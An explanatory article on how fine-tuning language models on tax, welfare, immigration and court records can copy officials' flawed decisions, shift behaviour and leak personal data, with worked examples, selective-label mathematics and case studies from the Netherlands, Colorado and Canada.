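# Alignment risks of fine-tuning AI models on tax, welfare, immigration and court records

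## What are state records, and what does fine-tuning on them do?

An administrative record is a record that an agency keeps to run a programme, such as a tax return, benefit file, visa decision or court judgment. Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. When an agency fine-tunes a language model (a model that reads and writes text) on its own records, the model treats new cases much as the agency's officials treated the old ones. Agencies often want this, but what officials did can differ from what the law was meant to do, or from what was true of the people concerned. The records also contain a lot of private information.

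Few researchers have trained language models on state records, so much of the evidence about the risks comes from older systems that score people and from fine-tuning experiments on other data.

Agencies want such models to cope with heavy workloads and tight budgets, and to treat similar cases alike. Wilkers (2026), in *ICE wants AI to take on more of its legal workload*, reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was looking for software to help its attorneys with growing demands from litigation and investigations. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites tight budgets as one reason AI appeals to governments. Its *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security* describes a 2015 Catalan law that keeps the energy on for poor households behind on their bills. Municipalities applied the law differently, and by one estimate more than half of eligible households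 missed out because the procedure was so cumbersome. A shared automated system now checks every household against the same criteria. That system follows fixed rules, so an agency can get consistency without training a model on past decisions. In the OECD's survey of 27 countries, only 40% of respondents thought that AI help in processing benefit applications was good for users.

### What the files hold

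Most files contain facts the person reported, notes officials wrote, a decision, and sometimes a later correction. The Social Security Administration's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2019), a public notice required by US law, lists the contents of an American benefit file, which include the application, the earnings record, supporting documents, letters, information from third parties, later changes of address or work, and denied claims.

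The IRS, the US federal tax agency, stated in a 2015 notice that its audit files draw on informants, other agencies and audits of other taxpayers, as well as on returns and account books. The files also document the decision whether to audit someone at all. Taxpayers cannot use the Privacy Act to inspect these files or to correct mistakes in them.

An American immigration file can contain applications, interview transcripts, arrest reports, memoranda, court proceedings and social media handles, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2017). The department adds that the file omits some data on how officials processed and decided the case. A court file holds the parties' written arguments, the court's orders and the judgment.

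The free text deserves the most suspicion, because caseworkers who know that others may read their notes about people write with those readers in mind. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper on how algorithms allocate scarce help, describes a child welfare agency's case notes, which cover interactions, observations and correspondence and can serve as evidence in court. *Claimant history*, guidance from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for staff who run the benefit Universal Credit, tells officials to record facts and never personal opinions. They must leave out details of fraud referrals, because claimants can ask to see the notes, and health information, because couples share one history. Some other exclusions are meant to protect staff and the department from "harm, embarrassment, or criticism".

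These rules are sensible for running a benefit, but they mean that the records used to train a model leave out some of what influenced the official's decision. Practice can also fall short of the rules. *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), found inadequate reasons for decisions and deficient record keeping in Universal Credit accounts.

Agencies made these records to run programmes, not to train models. ADR UK, a British programme that opens administrative data to researchers, defines it in *What is administrative data?* as information that arises when people use public services. The statistician David Hand calls it "data exhaust" because it is left over after an organisation has used it to operate. His *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (2018) gives an example of the problems this causes. An agency may change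 its definition of unemployment for operational reasons, and the figures from its benefits database are then no longer comparable over time, even though the database looks like an ideal source on unemployment.

An agency that reuses its records should check that they suit the new purpose. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general for US tax administration examined five IRS uses of AI and found testing documents for only one. IRS managers said they had checked the data, but they had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks.

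### One benefit file becomes a training example

Take an invented claimant of a means-tested benefit in a system like Britain's. Her file grows over two months.

| Date | Entry in the file | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | She applies and reports part-time wages, rent, two children, and a partner who moved out in January | Input text |
| 10 March | Officer's note: "Household. Claimant states partner left in January. Partner still named on tenancy. Have asked for proof." | Input text |
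| 28 March | Officer refuses the claim: the couple's joint income exceeds the limit | Recorded answer |
| 9 May | She sends a letter from the landlord; another officer revises the decision and awards the benefit from 3 March | The engineer has to choose |

An engineer removes her name and national insurance number, puts the March application and note under an instruction such as "decide this claim and give the reason", and stores the refusal as the label, which is the answer the model should produce. The input has to stop before 28 March, or it will reveal the decision. Labels can also be other kinds of text, such as the summaries of judgments that researchers fine-tuned a model to write in *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025).

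A careful engineer would add the landlord's letter to the input and use the revised decision. Ignoring the May entry would train the model on a refusal that the agency has withdrawn. Changing only "refused" to "awarded" would train it on an award that the original evidence didn't support, because the letter came later.

Even that takes some legal knowledge, because a later change doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. CPAG explains that in Britain a "revision" can correct a decision from the day it took effect, while a "supersession" changes it only from a later date. A supersession might only mean that her circumstances had changed. Engineers who treat the latest entry in every file as the truth will mislabel some correct decisions as wrong.

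Suppose instead that she never challenged the refusal. Under DWP's *Mandatory Reconsiderations*, a claimant who misses the time limit, and whose reason for lateness the department rejects, has no right of appeal against the original decision. The file then ends on 28 March, and it looks the same as the file of someone whose partner really did live there. (Fraud and audit records have a further gap, selective labels: outcomes exist only for the people whom officials chose to examine.)

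### What the training rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning compares those probabilities with the recorded answer and computes a penalty, the loss:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | x) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text of the file, y is the recorded answer, yₜ is the answer's token number t, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded answer, given the file. Training makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss over thousands or millions of files.

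The claimant's file gives an example, with the answer shortened to one word for simplicity. Before fine-tuning, the model leans towards an award and gives "refused", the recorded answer, a probability of 0.2, so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. The model now scores much better but is further from the truth, because the claimant was entitled to the money. The loss is calculated from the file, the recorded answer and the weights, without checking that answer against the law or against whether the partner had in fact moved out.

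The same holds across many files. Suppose that officials refused a share q of the claims that look alike to the model, and that the model gives "refused" a probability p. The average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q, so the loss is lowest when the model refuses at the same rate as the officials. If the law entitled all of 100 such claimants and officials refused 70, a model with p = 0.7 would have an average loss of about 0.61. A model that nearly always follows the law, with p = 0.05, would have a loss of about 2.11, more than three times as high. Real fine-tuning pushes the model toward the officials' rate, but it rarely reaches the exact minimum, and what the model learned earlier still has some effect.

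In the agencies' favour, fine-tuning can remove mistakes that individual officials make. If officials had wrongly refused only 10 of the 100 claims, through scattered slips, the model would end up near p = 0.1. An agency that always took the likelier answer would then award all 100 claims and do better than its own staff. But fine-tuning preserves mistakes that most officials share, for instance because of a bad instruction from head office or a common prejudice.

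### Risk scores, prompts and retrieval

Many of the systems that agencies have used for years produce a risk score, a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of some outcome, and are not language models. The IRS's *Disclosure of Official Information* defines one such score as a number that a mathematical technique gives each income tax return. Within each class of returns, a higher number means greater "examination potential", or a better prospect for an audit. A model of this type can copy the pattern of past audits, but unlike a language model, it cannot draft a refusal letter or answer a question about housing law. A language model might also recite a sentence from someone's file, which a scoring model cannot do. Language models can produce risk scores too, because their probability for "refused" can be used to rank people.

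We can learn a good deal from the failures of older risk scores about how fine-tuned models copy past decisions, because the training logic is nearly the same. But those failures are almost no evidence about side effects on other tasks, since a risk scorer has only one task.

An agency can also use a language model on its files without training it on them. It can put a file in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. This is zero-shot use if neither the training nor the prompt includes examples of the task. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tried a locally run language model and a tool that sorts text by topic on case records from a Canadian child welfare agency, and found that the tools missed developments that call for a social worker's judgment. Another method is retrieval, in which a search system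 finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Skianis, 2025) built a retrieval test on one million published Greek decisions and proposed the same collection as material for fine-tuning.

A file included in a prompt does not change the model's weights, so once the agency removes it, it has no effect on the next answer. Fine-tuning spreads a file's influence across weights that serve every later user, and deleting the original afterwards does not undo that. A system that retrieves old refusals as examples for new ones will also pass on their errors, but an official can at least look up which refusals it retrieved.

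Some projects both train a model on records and give it records to work with. The German justice ministries are paying for a language model that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) trains on unpublished court papers. According to TUM's *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)*, the model has to run on the courts' own computers because the files are too sensitive for outside providers. Paal and Radtke (2026), in *Training eines Sprachmodells in der Justiz*, a legal opinion for the Bavarian justice ministry, describe the planned uses: a table of the facts in dispute, a draft of the factual part of a judgment, and a timeline. For each use, the model would receive material from the current case file.

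### Alignment and the three risks

In AI research, alignment often means how well a model does what its developers or users want. That definition is too weak for a state programme, because the agency that trains the model may itself be breaking the law. Here, alignment means how well the model serves the programme's lawful purpose. The Social Security Administration, for example, says the purpose of its claims files is to determine who is entitled to benefits. A model that turns away entitled people fails that purpose, even if its decisions match those of the officials who handled such claims.

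The lawful purpose is often unclear, because statutes leave gaps, caseworkers have discretion, and people rely partly on past decisions to know what a rule means in practice. For borderline claims, the definition probably won't settle much. It is useful where a court has struck down a practice or an appeal has reversed a decision, because the standard then comes from outside the original decision.

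A model fine-tuned on state records can go wrong in three separate ways, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

A model fine-tuned on flawed decisions copies them. If officials refused claimants whose former partners were still on the tenancy, the model refuses the next claimant in that situation. Removing names from the files does not prevent this.

**Changed behaviour on other tasks.** The agency may use the same model to answer claimants' questions or summarise medical letters. Because all these tasks use the same weights, training on thousands of refused claims could unintentionally make the model more suspicious or less helpful in its other work. The training loss would not reveal this, because it measures only how well the model predicts the recorded answers.

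**Disclosure of personal data.** The model may reproduce details from the files it trained on, whether or not the decisions in them were correct. Removing identifying details first reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. According to Paal and Radtke, the German project's anonymisation software catches 94–96% of names, addresses and similar identifiers in judgments. In a collection with 100,000 such details, 4,000 to 6,000 would remain. The software catches 68–96% of other details, such as case numbers and the location of the court. This rate may be lower in extracts from case files, where handwritten notes digitise badly.

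## What has happened when language models were trained on such records?

Researchers have trained language models on state records only a few times. The biggest attempt used the Dutch population registers to predict births. It provides good evidence of how much a language model can learn from millions of files, but almost none of whether a model copies unfair decisions, because births aren't decisions made by officials. Two smaller projects, one with a homelessness nonprofit and one with Colorado's unemployment office, come closer to what an agency would do.

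### Turning registers into biographies

Statistics Netherlands holds linked registers on population, taxes, education, employment, benefits and housing. Different agencies made these registers for different purposes, so they are hard to combine. The employment register has about a billion rows, one for each month of each job contract since 2010. The household register has a row for each period that someone spent in a household, dated to the day. For *The Book of Life approach* (2025), Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues wrote software that turns such rows into a short text about one person, which they call a "book of life".

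The researcher gives the software a recipe that specifies which registers to draw on, which other people to include, and how to order and word the result. In the raw data, a man born in 1990 appears as "gbageslacht: 1, gbageboortejaar: 1990". The software looks up the codes and writes "Sex at birth: Male, Birth year: 1990". It turns some rows into full sentences, for example that "Johan lived in an unmarried couple with children household as a parent" between two dates.

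The team wrote over 100 million of these books about 4 million people, or roughly 25 versions per person, because they tried many recipes. Each book ran to about three pages, since training on longer ones would have needed too much computing power. To save space, one recipe kept only a person's five most recent households, and the employment histories kept only changes between payslips, such as a jump in salary or a lot of sick days. An agency that turned its own files into training text would face the same choices, and would decide what counts as an event in someone's life before any training began. Some recipes also put details of housemates into a person's book, so deleting one person's own book would leave details about them in their housemates' books.

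An earlier project had shown that a model can be trained on registers as if they were text. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) took Danish work and health records from 2008 to 2015 and gave each diagnosis, job type or income band its own artificial word. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, from scratch on the resulting sequences. The model, life2vec, first learned to fill in hidden words and recognise the right order of events, and then to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the methods they compared it with. Life2vec wasn't trained on ordinary language, so it can't draft a letter or answer a question. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Predicting human lives via sequences of life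 events*, co-author Tina Eliassi-Rad thinks nobody should use such tools to make predictions about real people, though the tools could help to check how policies affect people.

The Dutch books of life are written in plain language, so researchers can start from a model already trained on a great deal of text about marriages, jobs and house moves.

### How well the trained model predicted births

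The test came in 2024 with PreFer, a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, reported the results. Participants submitted eleven models based on the registers, and the organisers ranked them by a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of people flagged by the model who did have a child, with recall, the share of people who had a child whom the model flagged:

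F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The winning register model used decision trees, a conventional method that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no splits. Out of every 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The model flagged about 175 people and was right about 96 of them, a precision of 0.55. It missed the other 54 people who had a child, so its recall was 0.64 and its F1 score was 0.59. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure because a model that predicted no births would have been right about 85% of people.

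A fine-tuned language model and a life2vec-style transformer trained on life sequences both scored 0.57. A simple baseline using age, sex, existing children, partnership and education scored 0.19.

That baseline makes the other models look better than they are. It predicted a child only for people whose estimated chance of having one was at least 50%, and few people reach that level when only 15% have a child. The winning team and the language-model team chose the cut-offs that gave them the highest F1. Predicting that everyone would have a child would have produced an F1 of 0.26, higher than the baseline's, without using any data.

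Even the 0.57 overstates what the language model learned from the registers. The team had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on books that each included a decision-tree model's estimate of the probability of a birth. The team reported that the score came mainly from this estimate, and that results in its own tests were worse when the books left it out. Satish, Hafner and colleagues, in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, found that the language model still beat a simple demographic benchmark without the estimate. Ananthaswamy's *The Book of Life*, an article for Princeton's AI laboratory, describes a benchmark that used only people's age and sex, and adds that a better conventional algorithm still outperformed the language model.

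These results don't prove that language models are bad at this task, because the team could use only models small enough to run inside the statistics office's secure computers, and far stronger ones exist now. But there are signs that the records themselves were a large part of the problem. Very different methods got similar scores. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The winner's score hardly improved after the first 100,000 of its roughly 4 million training examples.

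PreFer also had a survey branch, where the organisers knew the outcomes of only 987 people in the training data. The best survey model scored 0.76, or 0.63 after Sivak and colleagues adjusted for births being more common in the survey. Much of its advantage came from questions about whether people planned to have children, which no register records. Chance also limits prediction, but the researchers simulated the chances of conception and pregnancy and estimated that a model with full information could still score about 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population. An agency therefore can't make up for unrecorded facts by adding another million files.

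Records can also accidentally reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples who live together partly from the fact that they later had a child, so a household entry for 2020 could hint at a birth in 2021. When the organisers left out the people whom this might affect, the language model's score fell from 0.57 to 0.54 and another model's fell from 0.50 to 0.36, while most of the others barely changed. A leak could explain these drops, but couples may also simply be easier to predict. Any agency that updates old entries with later information runs the risk that its model will look accurate in tests on old files but do worse on new claims, which have not yet been updated.

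Dutch law bars anyone from using predictions from this data in real life, according to Ananthaswamy, so no one has lost a benefit because of a book of life.

### Did fine-tuning widen the gaps between groups?

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) uses records from a nonprofit whose outreach workers visit people living on the street. The records cover 471 clients whom workers saw at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. They resemble the files of a public housing service, though they aren't state records.

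The models had to predict the best housing each client reached by 2021: still on the street, another temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing. The input listed facts such as age range, race, gender and earlier placements. Some versions also included a language model's summary of the workers' case notes. The researchers tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model zero-shot and after fine-tuning, and compared it with a random forest, a conventional model that combines many decision trees.

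The researchers measured fairness by the true positive rate. Among clients who ended up in a shelter, for example, this is the share for whom the model had predicted a shelter. The gap is the difference between a group's rate and the rate for everyone, and the mean gap averages this difference over the possible outcomes.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
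| Llama 70B, zero-shot, with note summaries | 0.308 | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with note summaries | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| The same, with the strongest predictor highlighted | 0.686 | 0.060 | 0.470 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.071 | 0.174 |

Fine-tuning appears to have tripled the accuracy and made the mean gap six times wider, and the note summaries then appear to have removed most of the gap. Lee and colleagues conclude roughly this and recommend combining fine-tuning with summaries.

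The data are too thin to support it. The researchers kept 15% of the clients, about 71 people, for testing. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so the test set probably included around 14 women, divided among four outcomes. If they were evenly divided, a different prediction for one woman would change women's true positive rate for an outcome by more than 25 percentage points. The results also vary erratically, as noise would. Summaries narrowed the gap in the fine-tuned model but widened it in the zero-shot one, and highlighting one fact in the prompt raised the largest gap from 0.097 to 0.470.

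The zero-shot model was also a poor baseline. It was right 23% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The zero-shot models tended to predict a shelter or transitional housing. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will have nearly equal true positive rates for every group, even though its predictions are useless. Much of the apparent loss of fairness may only mean that the fine-tuned model had begun to make different predictions for different people.

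The random forest had the same mean gap of 0.071 as the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the gap came from the data and had little to do with language models. Lee and colleagues attributed it mainly to the shortage of women in the training data, but adding extra examples of women didn't reliably help.

The strongest predictor of a client's housing was the best placement the client had reached before 2019. When the prompt highlighted that fact, the accuracy of a smaller zero-shot model rose from 0.331 to 0.615. So much of what a model can learn from the records is that people who got housing before tend to get it again. As Lee and colleagues point out, access to housing was already unequal, partly because of discrimination by landlords, and a model that relies on past placements may perpetuate that inequality.

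A much larger German dataset shows something similar. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people. The histories came from a long-running household survey, so this too is indirect evidence about state records. The model predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for decision trees. (Unlike in PreFer, the language model clearly won, perhaps because its general knowledge helps more when there are fewer examples to learn from.)

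The life histories the model generated also reproduced the gender pay gap and the fall in mothers' earnings, although nobody had trained it to link sex or motherhood to pay. These patterns are accurate as forecasts, but an agency that used such a model to estimate what a claimant could earn would build the pay gap into the award. Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of these patterns, since the text used to train the original model probably already described pay gaps.

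### Case notes as training text

The nonprofit's notes were short, and someone had already removed names and precise locations. Lee and colleagues warn that longer, more narrative notes might introduce biases that these did not. Child welfare notes are longer and more narrative. The Canadian agency that worked with Moon and colleagues supplied 52,748 of them on 720 families, an average of 73 per family.

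Moon and colleagues only prompted their model, the same small Llama 3.1 8B that the Dutch team used. They gave it one note at a time and asked whether the note showed progress on a goal in the family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. One of the researchers then read and labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 cases, asking colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

The model did fairly well on short cases, agreeing with the human labels on 80% of notes in cases that closed within 145 days. Agreement fell to 73% in cases that lasted longer than about eight months. Its typical mistake was to label notes as progress when they showed none. In cases of eight to thirteen months, it did this for 47% of the notes that had nothing to do with the plan. It also missed about 13–15% of the relevant notes, regardless of case length.

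Some of these errors have simple causes. The model didn't recognise a local hospital's acronym or a "Form 1", which the researchers knew meant the note was about mental health care. Where a goal mentioned a "safety plan", the model counted almost anything about safety. The researchers had replaced names with general labels, so if the plan required one parent to do something, the model gave credit when anybody did it. Fine-tuning on the agency's notes would probably teach a model the acronyms, but it couldn't restore the names. An agency that removes names to protect families can expect this kind of confusion.

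Other errors would be harder to correct through training. In one case, the plan was for separated parents to work with a mediator, but they never did, and the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them instead. Staff at the agency saw arguments both for and against counting this as progress. To train a model on such notes, someone has to label whether they show progress, and that person decides a question on which the agency's managers and frontline workers may disagree. In the longest cases, the plan went out of date, for instance when a parent was placed under house arrest, and the notes began to cover problems the plan had never mentioned.

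Moon and colleagues say the notes present cases through "the documented lens of frontline workers", and add that the agency's mandate and provincial policy shape what those workers write. A parent's account appears only as the worker heard it and chose to record it. Other researchers have studied such notes to learn about the agencies. Moon and colleagues cite Saxena and colleagues on how caseworkers' narratives describe risk, and Field and colleagues on racial disparities in the wording.

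Saxena and colleagues found that some older scoring tools used a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict whether a child would be mistreated. A language model trained on caseworkers' notes could pick up the same signal from the adjectives in them, even if nobody chose to include it. The file might describe a parent as uncooperative whether they are hiding something or have good reason to distrust the agency.

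### Colorado trains a model on its own claims

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe the clearest case of a model trained on an agency's own decision files. They worked with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department, which runs the state's unemployment insurance. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official called an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The fine-tuned model drafts those questions but does not decide the claim.

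The old files contained the claims and the questions that adjudicators had sent, but no instructions like those a user would type. The researchers gave larger language models the claims and their real questions, and had them write instructions that could have produced those questions, such as "Ask about the incident that occurred with the manager on Jan. 11". The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 46,000 examples to write the questions when given the claim and the instruction.

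They trained the model only on claims handled by adjudicators whom managers had named as among the most experienced, and they used a larger model to correct the grammar and make the questions more specific. Selecting adjudicators this way is sensible because it changes which officials the model imitates, but it depends on the managers' choice. If Colorado's veteran adjudicators tended to press people who quit over childcare harder than people who quit over pay, the model would learn to do so too, even with the grammar corrected.

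In the trial, eight adjudicators wrote questions for past claims, with the model in some weeks and without it in others. Members of the department's quality team then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. The adjudicators rewrote most of the model's drafts and used only 22% of them unchanged. The two who said it often suggested topics they would have missed wrote better questions with it, so it may help weaker or newer staff.

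Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent in 54% of comparisons and preferred the original questions in 31%, though there were only 90 comparisons. However, questions that adjudicators wrote without the model during the trial beat the original ones by a similar margin, perhaps because the adjudicators had more time or knew that someone was watching. An agency that compared the model only with its old files would have wrongly concluded that the model improved its staff's work.

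Magesh and colleagues measured the questions but not what happened to the claims afterwards, leaving appeal rates and decision times to future research. So the one trial of a model trained on an agency's own case files does not show whether the model made any decision more or less correct, or whether it picked up unfair habits from the adjudicators.

### Which other agencies and courts do this?

Few examples are public. The main one from the courts is GSJ, the German justice ministries' model. China's Supreme People's Court launched a legal language model called Faxin in 2024. Its training data reportedly includes court judgments, but it is unclear whether it also includes case files that the courts never published. (Published judgments leave a lot out, which matters for what a model can learn from them.)

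The Canadian agency should be listed separately because it tried a model on its notes but did not train one. The Dutch and Danish registers should also be listed separately because researchers used them for science, not to run a programme.

There may well be other models that outsiders can't see. Moon and colleagues note that most welfare agencies lack the resources to build AI tools and often buy them from private companies. Even an agency that buys a tool may not know whose files the model was trained on.

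## Why does a record of fraud or refusal not show who broke the rules?

An agency records fraud only if someone investigates. Everyone else's file looks clean, whether they were honest or were never checked. This is the problem of selective labels. Medicine has long had a version of it called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients who already seem ill, so the results don't reliably show how accurate a quicker test would be for everyone.

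A model trained on the files therefore learns partly what claimants did and partly what officials did. Most research on this uses mathematics and simulations to study models that score people, but the labels are flawed whatever kind of model is trained on them.

### What goes into a recorded offence

Let x stand for everything the model can see about a person. Write I for "officials investigate", Y for "the person really broke the rules" and R for "the file records an offence". Without an investigation there is no record, so

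P(R | x) = P(I | x) × P(R | I, x)

The people under investigation either broke the rules or didn't, and officials can record an offence in both cases. Splitting the last factor accordingly gives

P(R | x) = P(I | x) × [ t(x) × d(x) + (1 − t(x)) × w(x) ]

Here t(x) = P(Y | I, x) is the true offence rate among investigated people, so 1 − t(x) is the innocent share. The detection rate d(x) is the chance that investigating someone who broke the rules leads to a finding against them. The wrongful-finding rate w(x) is the chance that investigating someone who didn't break the rules leads to a finding against them.

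The agency largely controls P(I | x) through its budget, its rules for picking cases and any risk score it already uses, although tips from neighbours and employers also affect it. The rate t(x) depends on how claimants behave and on how officials pick them, since a good investigator finds more offenders than random selection would. Detection depends on investigators' skill and time and on how easy the offence is to hide. Wrongful findings depend on how much proof the agency demands and on whether people can get its mistakes corrected. The agency wants to learn how claimants behave, but the label also reflects all these other factors.

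Official checks can miss a large share of violations. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, the IRS estimated from a random sample of audits that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year in 2014–2016. Correcting for what the examiners had missed raised the estimate to $278 billion. If the correction is about right, the audits found only about half of the underreported tax. GAO's *TAX FRAUD* (2026) put the annual federal loss from fraud at between $116 billion and $304 billion. The range is wide partly because GAO had to simulate the fraud that nobody detected.

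Unlike fraud records, records of claim decisions leave no claimant out, because officials decide every claim. But a refusal label only records what the official decided, whether or not it was correct.

### Two groups with the same offence rate

Suppose a city has 1,000 claimants in the east and 1,000 in the west, and 20% of each group have broken the rules. Officials investigate a random 10% of the eastern group and a random 30% of the western group. They detect every offence among the people they investigate and never accuse anyone wrongly. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the east and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the west, so the files list 20 eastern offenders and 60 western ones. A model trained on all 2,000 claimants, with everyone not listed as an offender counted as honest, will rate western claimants three times as risky as eastern ones.

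Training only on the 400 investigated people repairs this. Officials found 20 offenders among 100 eastern claimants and 60 among 300 western ones, which is 20% both times. (It wouldn't repair a difference in wrongful findings. If officials also accused 10% of the innocent people they investigated in the west, the western rate would come out at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.)

The repair works only because officials picked people at random. In practice, they mostly follow tips and suspicions that may never be recorded. Suppose 100 people in each group of 1,000 seem evasive in an interview, and nobody writes this down. Among them, 56 have broken the rules, as have 144 of the other 900, so the overall rate is still 20%. In the east, officials investigate only the 100 evasive people and catch 56. In the west, they investigate their 100 evasive people plus 200 of the others, chosen at random, and catch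 56 + 32 = 88.

| How officials picked people | Who is in the training data | Estimated risk, east | Estimated risk, west |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | All claimants | 2% | 6% |
| At random | Investigated people only | 20% | 20% |
| Partly on suspicion | All claimants | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Partly on suspicion | Investigated people only | 56% | 29% |

The true risk is 20% in every row. In the last row the error reverses. Officials checked western claimants three times as often as eastern ones, and the model now rates eastern claimants as nearly twice as risky. Both estimates are too high because officials were good at spotting offenders.

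Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider police officers who search anyone whose chance of carrying contraband seems high enough, but set a lower bar for Black pedestrians. The lower that bar, the more people without contraband they search, and the smaller the share of searches that find anything. A model trained on the results of these searches therefore rates Black pedestrians as less risky than it would if the officers had been unbiased. The paper calls this bias reversal and proves that it holds quite generally. But if engineers count everyone the officers didn't search as innocent, or train the model to predict the search itself, the model inherits the officers' bias and rates Black pedestrians as more risky.

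To illustrate this, Rambachan and Roth took records of street searches in New York from 2008 to 2013, hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop, and varied the bias by deleting some searches. They found both effects. Their proof assumes that search results are truthful, so it doesn't cover officers who plant or ignore evidence. It also assumes that officers act on something missing from the data.

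So "bias in, bias out" is too simple for fraud findings, and an agency can't know the direction of the error without knowing how officials chose which cases to investigate. This matters for the welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, which learned from past investigations. The saying is more accurate for refusals, because a model trained on them learns to predict the official's decision itself.

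### When predictions choose the next checks

In the random-check example, the agency might now use the model to allocate next year's 400 investigations. If it divides them in proportion to the 20 eastern and 60 western offenders already recorded, officials again check 100 claimants in the east and 300 in the west, and find 20 and 60 offenders. The new labels seem to confirm the model, but they only repeat the old division of checks. If the agency instead sends all 400 checks to the west, the group with the higher score, officials find 80 offenders there and none in the east.

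In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out where such a loop ends. They model police records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

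When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, so the police never learn that the two places are alike. The possible shares follow a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With 20 red balls and 60 black ones, the red neighbourhood would end up with 25% of the patrols on average.

The result is worse when crime rates differ. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols. It gains balls slightly faster, each new ball makes another visit there more likely, and nothing offsets this. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. The neighbourhood with the higher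 rate should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop between patrols and crime records, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported crimes and crimes found by patrols count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of the patrols, which is a modest error. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, and the paper cites considerable evidence that they don't. A benefits agency relies on tips in a similar way, and some neighbours are surely quicker to report someone than others.

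They also propose correcting for this by discounting finds according to how often the police visit. If the officer goes to one neighbourhood 90% of the time, the police should discard 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the true rates. The urn is a very simple model, with two places and no information except counts, so a real agency with other evidence might avoid the total collapse. It would still need some source of labels that its own predictions don't control.

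*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of retraining going badly wrong even though the population never changes. Everyone who applies for a loan would repay it, but the lender's model slightly favours one type of applicant, who make up 10% of the total. The lender accepts only that type, sees that they all repay, and retrains the model on the results. The new model favours them as strongly as its settings allow, because it has no data showing that the other 90% would also repay. A visa office that concentrates its scrutiny on certain nationalities could reinforce that focus in a similar way.

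### More data and larger models

If each group had a million claimants instead of a thousand, the random checks would put 20,000 eastern offenders and 60,000 western ones in the files. The model's estimates would be more precise but would still differ by a factor of three. More examples bring the model closer to P(R | x), the rate in the records, and a larger model can fit that rate in finer detail, but the rate in the records still isn't the rate at which people break the rules.

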